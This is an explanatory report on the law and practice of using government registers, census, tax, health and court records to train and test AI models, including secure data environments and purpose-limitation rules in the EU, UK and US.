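# Government-held records as a source for training and evaluating AI

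## What government records are and how an AI model uses them

Governments keep records of where people live, what they earn, when they go into hospital and what courts decide about them. Public bodies need these records to run services and enforce laws, and statistical offices have long reused them to describe the population. Researchers now also use them to train and test AI models. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) describes life2vec, a model built from the job, income and hospital records of 3.25 million residents of Denmark. In the Netherlands, the organisers of an international contest called PreFer gave teams access to part of the national population records and asked them to predict who would have a child.

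### Administrative records, registers and censuses

Administrative data are records that a public body creates while running a service or enforcing a law. A tax office needs a person's income to work out her tax bill, and a hospital needs her diagnosis to treat her. Neither collects the information for research. *What is administrative data?*, by ADR UK, a British programme that gives researchers access to such records, lists schools, the health service, the courts and the benefits system as typical sources.

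Unlike administrative data, census data is collected specifically to produce statistics. The United Nations Statistics Division's *Handbook on Registers-Based Population and Housing Censuses* (2022) requires a census to record each person separately, cover a whole territory, refer to one point in time, recur at regular intervals and yield figures for small areas. ADR UK classes the census as administrative data, but this report keeps the two separate because the distinction matters for later questions about purpose. A survey is also designed to produce statistics, but it reaches only a sample of people, and only those who agree to answer. It can ask about opinions and feelings, which tax records don't include, but it is often too small to describe a small group or a single town.

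A register is a list that officials keep up to date, with a separate entry for each unit, such as a person, a dwelling or a firm. From here on, register data means administrative records on every resident that share a personal number. A country with good enough registers can stop sending out census forms. Denmark did so in 1981, when its statisticians compiled a full census from administrative registers alone, and the other Nordic countries followed. A census may therefore consist of reused administrative records.

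### Who is in the records and who is missing

A census is meant to count everyone, including homeless people and nomadic groups, and the people it misses are mostly those who do not answer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Data at the U.S. Census Bureau* (2025), when several visits to a household failed in 2020, the bureau filled in the answers from administrative records if it judged them reliable, and as a last resort it estimated the missing values statistically. A census compiled from registers instead misses people who have no entry. According to *Using population registers for migration and integration research*, a Danish personal number requires a right of residence, and people who come for three months or less cannot request one.

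Health records come from hospitals, clinics and pharmacies, and they cover people who seek care. Denmark's hospital register includes every hospital contact, but many residents don't appear in it. Savcisens and colleagues therefore required each person in their dataset to have at least twelve income records in 2015 but set no minimum for health records. A person with no hospital history may be healthy or may avoid doctors, and the register alone doesn't show which.

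Tax offices collect tax records largely from employers and pension funds. The Danish file used for life2vec has an entry for each taxable income a resident receives, including student grants and pensions, so it is close to complete for adults. It leaves out undeclared cash work and unpaid work such as looking after a parent.

Court records are the most selective of the four. Courts create them case by case, about people who sue, are sued or are charged with crimes. A dispute settled over the phone leaves no court record. Court records also differ in form from the other three, since much of their content is prose written by lawyers and judges.

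Categories also vary between offices. The Congressional Research Service notes that some American sources let a person be recorded as both Black and Hispanic while others force a choice, and that some programmes' records are more complete in one area than in another. Even a file that covers everybody can be hard to compare with another office's file.

### Linking one person's records

Most of the value for AI comes from joining these files. Since 1968, Denmark has given every resident a personal number, the CPR number, at birth or on immigration. *The Danish Nationwide Electrocardiogram (ECG) Cohort* notes that all the national administrative registers include it. Without a shared number, an office has to match people on name, sex, address and date of birth, and a misspelt name can make one person appear as two.

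Take an invented Danish resident, Maja. Her birth falls on 12 March 1985. She starts a new job as a hairdresser on 1 June 2010, files a tax return on 1 May 2011 and enters hospital with a torn calf muscle on 24 February 2012. Four separate registers hold these facts. The statistical office joins them on her CPR number and then replaces the number with a code, which gives researchers something like this:

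| Person code | Source | Date | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48213 | Population register | 12 March 1985 | Birth; female; Denmark |
| 48213 | Employment records | 1 June 2010 | New job; occupation 5141 |
| 48213 | Tax records | 1 May 2011 | Return for 2010; 262,000 kroner |
| 48213 | Hospital register | 24 February 2012 | Emergency admission; diagnosis S86 |

The code 48213 is a pseudonym. The Dutch version is the RIN, an artificial number that stays the same for one person across all datasets, according to ELAN DCC's *Importing data in the external environment*. Pseudonymised data are not anonymous. Maja's name has been removed, but a colleague who remembers the day she went to hospital could find her row, and with it her income. Statistics Netherlands' *Services Catalogue 2024* warns that its coded files are so detailed that combining them can reveal who someone is.

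### The same life as codes and as text

Conventional statistical methods need one row per person with a number in every cell, and records of a person's life do not fit that format well. For example, the Dutch log of who lived with whom has about 200 million entries, each with a start and an end date. The PreFer organisers offered teams a ready-made flat file that reduced this log to each person's household type at the end of 2019 and of 2020.

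Savcisens and colleagues avoided the flat row by writing each life as a sequence of codes, much as a sentence is a sequence of words. A job becomes a code such as POS_5141, from the international list of occupations. Income becomes one of a hundred levels. Diagnoses shrink to their first three characters, which leaves 704 of them. Every event also carries the person's age and a day count that starts on 1 January 2008, when their data begin. In that style, with invented labels for everything except the job, Maja's record reads:

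- Background: FEMALE, DENMARK, BIRTH_MONTH_3, BIRTH_YEAR_1985
- Day 883, age 25: POS_5141
- Day 1217, age 26: INCOME_38
- Day 1516, age 26: DIAG_S86, INPATIENT, EMERGENCY

The alternative is to write the records in plain language. Verhagen, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *The Book of Life approach*, entered PreFer with software that turns Dutch register entries into short biographies. They produced some 100 million biographies, each around three pages long, covering 4 million people. The software's dictionary replaces a raw entry such as "gbageslacht: 1" with "Sex at birth: Male". Maja's biography might read: "Sex at birth: female. Birth: March 1985, Denmark. On 1 June 2010 she started work as a hairdresser. Her tax return for 2010 showed an income of 262,000 kroner. On 24 February 2012 she entered hospital as an emergency with an injury to a muscle in the lower leg."

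The choice affects how much the model can draw on beyond the records themselves. POS_5141 starts as an arbitrary symbol in life2vec, which has to learn its meaning entirely from the records. The model can learn a lot this way. After training, it had arranged the hundred income levels in the correct order, though nobody had supplied that order. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, has already been trained on a great deal of internet text that mentions hairdressers, and it can use that when it processes a biography in words. Neither version explains why Maja changed jobs. Verhagen and colleagues identify this as a weakness of all such logs, which are unlikely to contain illegal behaviour and contain nothing of people's own experience.

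### Training, fine-tuning and evaluation

An AI model of this kind is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these numbers using examples.

To train the model on Maja's sequence, the program hides one code, say POS_5141 (hairdresser), and runs the rest through the model, which returns a probability for every code in the vocabulary. If the model gives the hidden code 2 per cent, the program shifts all the weights very slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. It repeats this with other hidden codes and other people, millions of times. Savcisens and colleagues combined this exercise with another that trains the model on the order of events. Developers call this broad first stage pretraining.

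Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of data, usually to answer one question. Maja's item now consists of her record up to 24 February 2012, a question (is she back at work within six months?) and the true answer (yes). For life2vec, one such question was whether a person aged 35 to 55 would survive the four years after 1 January 2016. Developers can fine-tune a language model in the same way, using the biography instead of the codes.

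Evaluation uses the same materials but does not change the model's weights. The model receives Maja's record and the question but not the true answer, and a scoring program then compares its answer with the true one. If the model gives a 70 per cent chance that she is back at work, that counts in its favour. The same person must not be used for both training and testing, since a model trained on her answer might simply reproduce it. Savcisens and colleagues therefore split the residents in their data at random, with 2,276,460 for training, 487,812 for choosing between versions of the model and another 487,812 for the final test. The model being tested need not have been trained on government records. A researcher can give an outside developer's chatbot the same test, or compare its answers with census figures for whole groups.

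Evaluating a model on government records produces a few scores. If the score is the share of correct answers among 487,812 people, changing one person's outcome moves it by about 0.0002 percentage points. Training produces the model's weights, a file that can be applied to new people long after the records are locked away again. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* that whoever receives the weights can copy and examine them without limit, and that the sender cannot get them back. A provider that keeps the weights and only answers queries can switch the service off. A simple regression has only a handful of weights, which are summary statistics, but a large model has billions, enough to retain details of individual records.

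### Secure data environments and the Five Safes

Researchers rarely receive their own copies of files like Maja's. They work in a secure data environment, also called a trusted research environment, which is a controlled computer system where approved people analyse the records and from which nothing leaves without review. Many of these systems follow the Five Safes, a framework that divides the decision to grant access into questions about projects, people, data, settings and outputs. According to the UK Data Service's *What is the Five Safes framework?*, Britain's Office for National Statistics and other data providers developed it in the 2010s.

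Statistics Netherlands, which runs the environment that the PreFer teams used, has safeguards for projects, researchers and data. It asks each applicant for a purpose, research questions and a list of datasets, and opens only the files that the questions require. It authorises institutions whose main activity is research, and each researcher must sign a confidentiality statement and pass a test, according to Statistics Netherlands' *Microdata*. In the data, codes replace names and numbers.

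Safe settings concern where the work happens. Researchers can use the Dutch environment remotely. American researchers who want restricted federal data have to travel to one of 33 centres, after an application that can take 12 to 24 weeks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Statistical System* (2024). NHS England's *Safe outputs* forbids users of the English health service's environment to take screenshots or copy figures out by hand. The operator also decides how much computing power users get. Statistics Netherlands has a shared desktop server and a separate high-performance computing facility. For logistical reasons, Verhagen and colleagues wrote all their biographies on the desktop server, with four processors and 48 gigabytes of memory.

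Safe outputs depend on checking results before they leave the microdata environment. Statistics Netherlands' *Guidelines for microdata environment output* (2026) assign two checkers, who aim to finish each output within an hour. Every table cell must be based on at least ten people. Maximum and minimum values can't be released because they usually belong to one person. Residuals, the differences between a model's predictions and the true values for each person, can't be released either. Researchers should therefore be able to release an average test score easily, but not a list of each person's scores.

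Trained models fit this system badly. The Dutch rules require any statistical model to have at least ten more observations than parameters. That is sensible for a regression, but read literally, it bars every neural network with more weights than there are people in the data. A checker also cannot read a few million weights in an hour. *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) reports that researchers in British environments can already use machine learning but cannot export the models they train, so nobody outside can reproduce their results.

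*The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (2025) explains that a data holder with limited resources can concentrate on some of the five questions and still control the overall risk, for instance by allowing very detailed data in a very strict setting. This works while the data stay in that setting. Once a trained model's weights leave it, the remaining protection has to come from the weights themselves and from any conditions on whoever receives them.

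### Why the matter is disputed

*The Role of Government as a Provider of Data for Artificial Intelligence* (Rogerson, Rahim and colleagues, 2024) lists better public services, research to inform policy and support for a domestic AI industry among the reasons for governments to open their records to AI developers. It lists public trust and privacy law among the difficulties. People often have little choice about giving their details to a hospital or tax office, and they give them for treatment or tax. There is disagreement about whether those details may then be used to build a model, whether the people concerned should be asked first, how much of their information the model retains, and who should benefit.

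## Purpose limits: when a record may be reused to build a model

Purpose limitation is the legal rule that an organisation may reuse personal data only for purposes compatible with the original one, or for purposes that a law specially permits. The hospital that admitted Maja in 2012 recorded her diagnosis so that its staff could treat her. Using that diagnosis to train or test a model is a secondary use. The rule allows this only if somebody names the new purpose and finds a legal ground for it. The EU, the UK and the US differ mainly in who decides whether a reuse is allowed and what happens if that decision is wrong.

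Purpose limits are harder to apply to models than to older research. A statistician compiles a table of hospital admissions to answer a particular question, but a model's weights remain after the project ends and can be put to other uses. A lawful purpose at the time of training therefore guarantees little about later use.

### Compatible purposes and research in EU law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, sets out the rule in Article 5(1)(b). An organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and it may not process them further in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. When it wants to do something new, Article 6(4) requires it to weigh five things:

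- how close the new purpose is to the old one;
- the context of the collection, especially the organisation's relationship with the people concerned;
- how sensitive the data are;
- what the new use could do to those people;
- what safeguards exist, such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

The organisation makes this judgement itself. It does not need to if the person consents, or if an EU or national law provides for the new use as a proportionate way of protecting certain public interests, including taxation, public health and social security.

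Article 5(1)(b) treats further processing for scientific research or statistics as compatible with the original purpose, provided that the researchers comply with Article 89. That article requires safeguards that limit the data to what the project needs, and requires researchers to use data that don't identify anyone whenever such data would be enough.

Hospital records are also subject to Article 9, which prohibits the processing of health data unless an exception applies. The research exception, Article 9(2)(j), depends on an EU or national law with its own safeguards, so the rules vary by country. Denmark's Data Protection Act allows researchers to process health data without consent for studies of significant importance to society, and bars any later use of the same data except for research or statistics. A Danish team can train a model on the hospital register under this provision, but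 nobody may use the research copy of Maja's record to set her insurance premium.

The exception for statistics has a stricter condition. The GDPR's preamble describes a statistical purpose as one whose result is aggregate data that is not used for decisions about a particular person. Training a model on millions of records resembles statistics, but many of the most useful models score named people and so do not fit this description. Developers therefore rely on the research exception, but the GDPR's binding articles do not define scientific research. The preamble says the term should be read broadly, to include technological development and privately funded research. Whether it covers a company training a product is still open to dispute.

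### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a definition of scientific research as part of the Digital Omnibus, a bill that amends several digital laws. The definition, quoted in Wyber's *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (2026), does not mention AI. It would require research to add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways, aim at the growth of society's knowledge and wellbeing, and follow the ethical standards of its field. Research could also support innovation and serve a commercial interest.

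Some members of the European Parliament have tabled amendments confirming that developing, training and testing AI systems can be scientific research, while others, from the far left and the far right, would exclude it. The two members in charge of the bill also disagree. Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative, follows the OECD's template for research and development. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat, would drop the sentence on commercial interests and limit research to autonomous work in the public interest. Wyber, whose organisation represents universities and libraries, argues that excluding AI would clash with the Commission's campaign to attract AI researchers to Europe. Science Europe's *Position Statement Digital Omnibus*, issued in November 2026, asks for a definition based on the method of the work, whatever its expected application. That would probably favour evaluation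 over training, because a test with a stated question and published results is recognisably research, while pretraining a commercial model often is not.

The member states announced their own version on 21 October 2026, in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). During the negotiations, the Council presidency had proposed wording under which research counts as a compatible purpose with no further test. The member states also want a new article on AI. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), it would let a developer process personal data to build or run an AI system on the ground of legitimate interest. This existing ground requires no consent, but the developer's interest has to outweigh the interests of the people concerned, who keep a right to object. Many companies already rely on it for training, though lawyers dispute whether they may. The campaign group noyb says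 in *AI* (2026) that the change creates "massive loopholes for AI".

For government records, the loophole is smaller than that suggests. The GDPR does not let public authorities rely on legitimate interest when they carry out their official tasks, so a tax office could not use the new article to hand over its files. The article would allow health data in a training set only if it was there incidentally, which a hospital archive could hardly be. A company that found health data would have to delete it or, if that proved technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs. The article would matter more for records that a company has already obtained lawfully, for example because they are public. It is not yet law. Final negotiations can start only after Parliament settles its position, which Cornelißen reports it expects to do in February 2027.

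### Permits under the European Health Data Space

The EU has adopted a more specific law for health records, Regulation 2025/327 on the European Health Data Space. It entered into force in March 2025 and applies in stages, which are listed in EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327* (2025). The general application date is 26 March 2027, but the rules on secondary use apply from 26 March 2029, or from 2031 for genetic data and some other categories.

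The GDPR allows a hospital to share records for research if it finds a legal ground, but the new regulation requires it to make them available when a public body has approved the use. The duty covers patient records, reimbursement claims and disease registries, among other data, and exempts only individuals and very small firms. The text appears in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)197*.

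Any person or organisation may apply for a permit from a health data access body, a public authority that each member state must designate. A company that wants to train a triage model, which predicts which emergency patients need a bed, would state its purpose, the expected benefit, the data it needs and its safeguards. If it wants pseudonymised data, it must also explain why anonymous data would not be enough. The access body checks that the purpose is on the permitted list, that the data are necessary for it and that the applicant has the right expertise. It has three months to decide and can take three more. It must publish applications on receipt, and permits and refusals, with reasons, within 30 working days. A permit lasts for up to ten years, and the body can extend it once.

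The company then works inside a secure processing environment, the regulation's name for a secure data environment. Its staff may download only non-personal data, and whatever they publish must be anonymous. A later section discusses the difficult question of whether a trained model counts as anonymous.

Article 53 lists the permitted purposes. It reserves public health protection, policymaking and official statistics for public bodies. Other applicants can ask for data for teaching, for improving care and for scientific research, and the research item expressly includes "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms". The algorithm has to belong to research on health or care that aims to benefit patients, health professionals or health administrators. A profit motive is no obstacle. Article 54 forbids other uses even with a permit:

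- decisions that harm people, individually or as a group, on the basis of their health data;
- job offers, insurance, credit and similar terms that discriminate on the basis of those data;
- advertising;
- harmful or addictive products;
- anything that breaks national ethics law.

Anyone who uses the data for one of these purposes, takes personal data out of the environment or tries to identify somebody can be fined up to €20 million. For a company, the maximum is 4 per cent of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

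Article 54 covers the use of data more clearly than the use of models trained on that data. If the company trains its triage model lawfully and later sells it to an insurer, the insurer could run the model on its own customers' records and raise some premiums without processing any record that the company obtained under the permit. On a strict reading, nobody would have done what Article 54 prohibits, although the model exists only because of the permit. The access body can close this gap by attaching a condition on later uses of the model to the permit, but the regulation does not require it to.

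### Research powers in the United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended the British version. The Act defines scientific research, a term EU lawmakers are still arguing over, as any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether publicly or privately funded, commercial or not. The House of Lords voted to require that the research be in the public interest, but the House of Commons removed that condition. A chatbot company can therefore argue that its training runs are scientific research, and the regulator or a court would have to decide whether that description is reasonable.

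Research remains a compatible purpose under the amended rules if researchers meet certain conditions. They must use data that do not identify people whenever such data would be enough, and their processing must not be likely to cause anyone substantial damage or distress. Except in approved medical research, they must not use the processing to make decisions about a particular person in the data. The Act also lists purposes that always count as compatible, including detecting crime, assessing tax and protecting vulnerable people.

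These provisions do not require a government department to share its files or give it the power to do so. It needs a separate legal power to share them, and the research chapter of the Digital Economy Act 2017 provides one. A public authority may disclose information for research if someone first processes it so that nobody can reasonably work out who the people in it are, if the research is in the public interest, and if the UK Statistics Authority has accredited the researchers. The public-interest condition that the Commons removed from the other Act therefore still applies when a researcher seeks data under this power. The power is also optional, so a department can refuse a project it dislikes.

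The 2017 Act's research power excludes health and adult social care. Researchers get English hospital records through other routes, which rest on medical confidentiality and health service approvals. Those routes were at issue in the dispute over Foresight, a model that researchers trained on NHS records.

### Need to know and routine use in the United States

The US has no general privacy law, but the Privacy Act of 1974 covers records about individuals that federal agencies keep in a system of records, meaning a set of files from which staff retrieve information by name or number. An agency may not disclose such a record without the person's written consent unless one of a dozen exceptions applies. *Using AI to Improve the Government* (Frazier, 2025) identifies the exceptions that agencies rely on most, and two of them matter here. The need-to-know exception covers the agency's own officers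 and employees who need the record for their duties. The routine-use exception covers disclosure to outsiders for a purpose that the agency has announced in a system of records notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

The Act defines a routine use as one compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record, so American law also contains the European idea of compatible use. But the agency itself decides which uses are compatible, and it informs the public through a notice that few people read. The Act also has an exception for statistical research, but it allows agencies to transfer records only in a form that does not identify individuals.

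Hospitals and insurers come under a different law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). It lets a hospital use patient records without the patient's permission for treatment, billing and its own operations, including quality improvement. An outside research team generally needs the patient's authorisation, a waiver from a review board, or data without identifying details.

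Several lawsuits in 2025 concerned the need-to-know exception. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that President Trump set up that January, had gained access to several agencies' databases, and its members had fed Education Department data into an AI system. Frazier argued that entering identifiable records into a company's AI system amounts to disclosure, because it gives the company access. Frazier conceded that the question would be less clear if the model ran on the government's own computers. On Frazier's view, the need-to-know exception could not apply, because DOGE's members were not employees of the Education Department.

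The higher courts were more receptive to the government. In March 2025 a federal judge in Maryland ordered the Education Department, the Treasury and the government's personnel office to stop sharing personal data with DOGE. An appeals court suspended the order within weeks and set it aside in August. It reasoned in part that people modernising an agency's software may well need access to whole databases. In a separate case over Social Security records, Judge Ellen Hollander let DOGE staff see anonymised data but required a written explanation of why they needed any record that identified someone. The Supreme Court suspended that order on 6 June 2025 while the case continued. In January 2026 the Justice Department told the Maryland court that DOGE staff had shared Social Security data through an outside server that the agency had not approved.

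These cases were about access, and no court ruled on training a model, but the reasoning is still relevant to it. Judge Hollander's order tied need to the individual record. Training would be hard to justify under that standard, because it uses every record and depends on none in particular. If need can instead be shown for a broad task such as modernising software or finding fraud, the exception would cover almost any model that an agency's own staff want to build.

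In June 2025 the US federal health department gave details of people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to the Department of Homeland Security, which enforces immigration law. Twenty states sued. In August Judge Vince Chhabria blocked the use of their residents' data for immigration enforcement, chiefly because the agencies had abandoned a long-standing policy without a reasoned explanation. The health department then published a new policy. In December 2025 the judge allowed immigration officers to receive basic details such as addresses and immigration status, but kept the block on the rest. The outcome depended mainly on procedure and on what other statutes authorised. It depended much less on whether immigration enforcement was compatible with the reason people had enrolled, which would have been the main question under Article 6(4) of the GDPR.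 However, a European government could have avoided that test by passing a law.

### What federal guidance leaves out

The rules that American agencies follow when they use AI come largely from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In January 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, convened twelve experts to list the privacy risks and difficulties of AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares OMB's guidance, as of January 2026, with ten of the difficulties. The guidance fully addressed two (staff skills and the ability to expand AI systems with privacy protections in place) and partly addressed the other eight.

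The experts include secondary use in their list of ten risks. Their example is health data that a clinic collects for patient care and a developer then uses to train a model for another purpose. They warned that broad routine-use notices could let agencies reuse data this way without the usual checks. OMB's main AI memorandum names no specific privacy risks of this kind and acknowledges that its list of risk factors leaves out privacy.

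Several of the gaps concern model building. OMB has privacy requirements for AI that agencies buy, but GAO found no clear rules or best practices on privacy for AI that agencies develop themselves. The guidance does not cover how to keep sensitive records separate inside a training set, or how to prevent leaks while an agency tests a model, although the experts thought it hard to test a model properly without such records. It names no tools for differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change what is published. It also does not explain how to carry out the privacy impact assessment that federal law requires for new systems when the system is an AI model. GAO recommended that OMB fill the gaps with new guidance or through existing councils of agency officials, and OMB gave no comments. GAO compared documents with a list, so it identified missing instructions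 but did not measure how often agencies misuse records.

### Models built on unlawfully used records

If an agency breaks the Privacy Act, the person concerned can sue. A court can order the agency to correct a record or release it to that person, and can award damages for intentional or wilful violations. An official who knowingly makes an unlawful disclosure commits a misdemeanour punishable by a fine of up to $5,000. *A 21st Century Privacy Act*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these remedies do not address the real problem. Congress wrote the Act for paper files, when an agency could repair a violation by putting the folder back in the drawer. The Act does not require an agency to delete data it obtained unlawfully, or anyone to delete a model trained on them, and it provides no clear way to stop the model's use.

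The think tank wants Congress to borrow a remedy from consumer law, algorithmic disgorgement, which requires a wrongdoer to delete the model as well as the data. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has used it since 2019, when it ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to destroy any algorithms derived from Facebook users' data. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo app, delete facial recognition models built from its users' pictures. Under the proposal, the duty to delete would also apply to other agencies, contractors and companies that received the data, even if they did not know of the violation. An agency could delay deletion for up to 90 days if withdrawing the model would seriously damage an essential public service, and a federal judge could approve one extension.

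The argument for deletion is that if an agency can keep the model after losing in court, it has little reason to obey the law beforehand. But destroying a useful medical model over a small number of unlawful records could harm patients who had no part in the violation. The think tank accepts an exception for trivial use, with the burden of proof on the agency. That burden may be heavy, because the agency would have to show that a handful of records made no material difference to a model with millions of weights, and GAO's experts warned that it can be hard to separate sensitive data from a finished product.

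European regulators have broader powers. The GDPR lets them order an organisation to erase personal data, and the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that such an order can extend to the model itself when milder measures would not be enough. Article 63 of the European Health Data Space regulation lets an access body revoke a permit, halt the processing and exclude a user for up to five years, but gives it no express power over a model that has already left the secure processing environment.

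A broader American proposal came in February 2026 from the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives. *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government* recommends that Congress regulate data according to why it is processed. The Act's duties now attach to the system that holds the record, so a staff directory and an investigative database face much the same requirements. According to the blueprint, this makes harmless uses needlessly difficult and lets dangerous ones escape proper scrutiny. The proposal would replace the need-to-know and routine-use exceptions with a list of permitted purposes. It would also let courts grant equitable relief, meaning orders other than damages, which could include an order to delete a model. Trahan's office presents this as the start of a debate that will run into the next Congress, so the 1974 exceptions will remain in force for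 some time.

### Three models and their purposes

A triage model trained on hospital records is the easiest case to justify under purpose limits, because the hospital recorded the diagnoses to treat patients and the model is meant to help treat later ones. In the EU, a developer can rely on national research law now and on Article 53 of the European Health Data Space Regulation from 2029. An American hospital can probably build such a model from its own records as part of its operations, while an outside company needs another route under HIPAA. In England, the developer needs the health service's approval. Problems arise after training if someone uses the model for insurance or recruitment, because most of these rules govern access to the records and few apply to the trained model.

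A fraud model trained on benefit files is harder to judge. If Maja claims housing benefit, the office already has to check that she qualifies, so looking for fraud is close to the original purpose. But the consequences for her could be serious, which counts against compatibility under Article 6(4). The research exception is a poor fit because the model is meant to select individuals for investigation. European governments therefore tend to pass a law authorising the use, and that law has to be proportionate. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the Dutch legislation behind SyRI, a system that combined tax, benefit and other records to flag people at risk of committing fraud. The government had revealed so little about how the system worked that the court could not verify whether the intrusion was justified. British law is more permissive. It always treats detecting crime as compatible,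 and the Digital Economy Act has a separate power for sharing data to combat fraud. In the US, an agency that trains the model on its own files can invoke need to know, as the Social Security Administration did for DOGE.

A general chatbot has no particular purpose to compare with the one for which a record was collected. Its developer cannot know whether customers will use it to write poems or to screen tenants, so a "specified and explicit" purpose is hard to give. A health data permit would not cover the chatbot, because the algorithm has to serve health or care. In Britain, the developer might meet the 2025 Act's loose definition of research and still fail the public-interest condition for obtaining the files. An American agency would need a published routine use that it could defend as compatible with the original purpose. Records are more likely to enter a chatbot's training data by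 accident. The Center for American Progress raises the case of an official who uploads records to a commercial model that trains on whatever its users enter. OMB's purchasing rules tell agencies to prohibit such training in their contracts unless they explicitly agree to it, but those contracts do not cover an employee's private account.

Testing the same chatbot is different because a test has a definite purpose. Article 53 lists the testing and evaluation of algorithms alongside training, so a developer could apply to check a chatbot's medical answers against hospital records inside the secure environment. The developer would have to bring the model into that environment, which a company that keeps its weights secret may refuse to do. Under Article 69, an applicant can instead send the access body a question, receive only anonymous statistics in reply, and compare them with the chatbot's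 answers without running it on any patient's record.

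## Census confidentiality and tax secrecy

Purpose limitation leaves agencies some discretion. An agency can argue that a new use is close enough to the old one, and under the US Privacy Act it can announce a new routine use for its own files. Stricter laws remove that discretion for some records. The US Census Bureau may use people's answers only for statistics. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, must keep a tax return secret unless Congress has written an exception for that kind of disclosure.

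### Three American secrecy laws

The Census Bureau's *Title 13* reproduces the two main confidentiality provisions of Title 13 of the US Code, which governs the bureau. Section 9 forbids staff to use the information it collects for anything other than "the statistical purposes for which it is supplied". They may not publish anything that would let a reader identify one person's or firm's data, and only sworn staff may examine individual reports. If a firm keeps a copy of its form, no other agency can demand that copy, and no court can admit it as evidence without the firm's consent.

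Section 214 makes wrongful disclosure a crime, with up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $5,000. The Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025) notes that general sentencing law may raise the fine, and the bureau warns researchers that they could be fined $250,000.

The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002 (CIPSEA) extends a similar rule to other federal agencies when they collect information under a pledge of confidentiality and exclusively for statistics. The agency may then disclose identifiable information for another use only if the respondent gives informed consent, the head of the agency approves and no other law forbids it.

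CIPSEA's definitions, in the U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*, matter most for AI. A statistical purpose is describing, estimating or analyzing the characteristics of groups without identifying their members, or developing methods and procedures that support such work. A nonstatistical purpose is any other use of data in identifiable form, including one that "affects the rights, privileges, or benefits of a particular identifiable respondent". Data are in identifiable form if someone could reasonably infer, directly or indirectly, whom they concern.

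Tax secrecy has a different structure. Section 6103 of *Title 26—Internal Revenue Code* makes all returns and "return information" confidential, then lists who may receive them and on what conditions. Return information is nearly everything the IRS holds about a taxpayer, including whether it is auditing her. The definition excludes only data that nobody can connect, directly or indirectly, with a particular taxpayer. Congress imposed these limits after the Watergate scandal exposed abuses of tax files, as Raymond (2026) recounts in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*.

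The same fact can therefore be protected differently depending on how the government got it. Suppose an American hairdresser reports her income on her tax return and again in a Census Bureau survey. The IRS can use the return to audit her, but nobody can use the survey answer for that, even if the two figures disagree.

The usual defence of this strictness is that statistics become less accurate and less complete when people lose trust in confidentiality pledges, as Congress found in CIPSEA. Lee (2025), in *Census Quality Reinforcement Task Force Response to the RFI*, makes the same argument on behalf of a group of census experts and civil rights organisations. Lee wants a clear "functional separation" between statistical and other uses, under which other agencies can send files to the Census Bureau for its censuses and surveys, but the bureau can't send personal information back.

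Lee concedes that the separation can hinder research. A federal commission on evidence-based policy found in 2017 that the patchwork of statutes makes agencies reluctant to share records even for statistics that the law allows, and that it can keep researchers from using earnings and tax data. The commission proposed a new national service for linking data securely, but Lee would address these problems within the existing confidentiality rules, partly with methods that let two offices compute a joint result without showing each other their files. Estonia's education ministry and tax board have used one such method to study education and income.

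### How researchers reach census records

Only sworn staff may see individual reports, so the bureau swears in outside researchers to give them access. Researchers start at the Standard Application Process portal, which Congress required in 2018. According to the Census Bureau, the portal serves as a catalogue and a common application form for 16 federal statistical agencies and units. Researchers propose a project and list the files it needs. Most of the bureau's business data and some of its household data contain tax information, and the bureau and the IRS both review proposals to use those files, against separate criteria. Once an agency approves a proposal, it begins its own security paperwork.

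The researcher then needs special sworn status, which requires a background investigation and fingerprinting. The Census Bureau's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026) requires applicants to have lived in the United States for at least three of the previous five years. The duty of confidentiality lasts for life, and breaching it carries the same penalties as for the bureau's employees. Nobody has a right to this status, and Title 13 allows the bureau to grant it only to people who will help with its own work.

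For that reason, every project that uses restricted census data must benefit the bureau's data programmes. A study might show, for example, that a survey undercounts second jobs. The researcher promises the benefit in the proposal, reports on it each year and certifies it at the end. The bureau withholds the final results until it receives the certificate.

Researchers work at a research data centre, though some projects qualify for remote access. The centre holds no data. Its terminals have no hard drives and connect to the bureau's servers, which have a limited range of statistical software and no internet connection. Researchers can't load files themselves, so staff would have to approve and upload any language model a team wanted to use. If a team wants to add outside data that its proposal did not list, the bureau asks how that data would serve the promised benefit.

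Reviewers must clear everything a researcher takes out, including handwritten notes. Researchers should allow at least six weeks for a typical set of results. The reviewers prefer estimates, such as regression coefficients, to large tables, and they strongly discourage requests for results that won't be published. They also track the total released from each project, so splitting a large request into small ones doesn't help.

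These rules fit neural networks badly. The Dutch limit on parameters excludes most large networks, while the main American check could let them through. American reviewers look at whether each estimate is based on enough people. A network trained on three million people passes that check easily, since every weight depends on the whole sample, but it may still have memorised somebody's record. Under a stricter rule in the handbook, revealing that a person or firm is in the data counts as a disclosure. The bureau therefore could not release a model if an outsider could work out from its behaviour whose records it was trained on.

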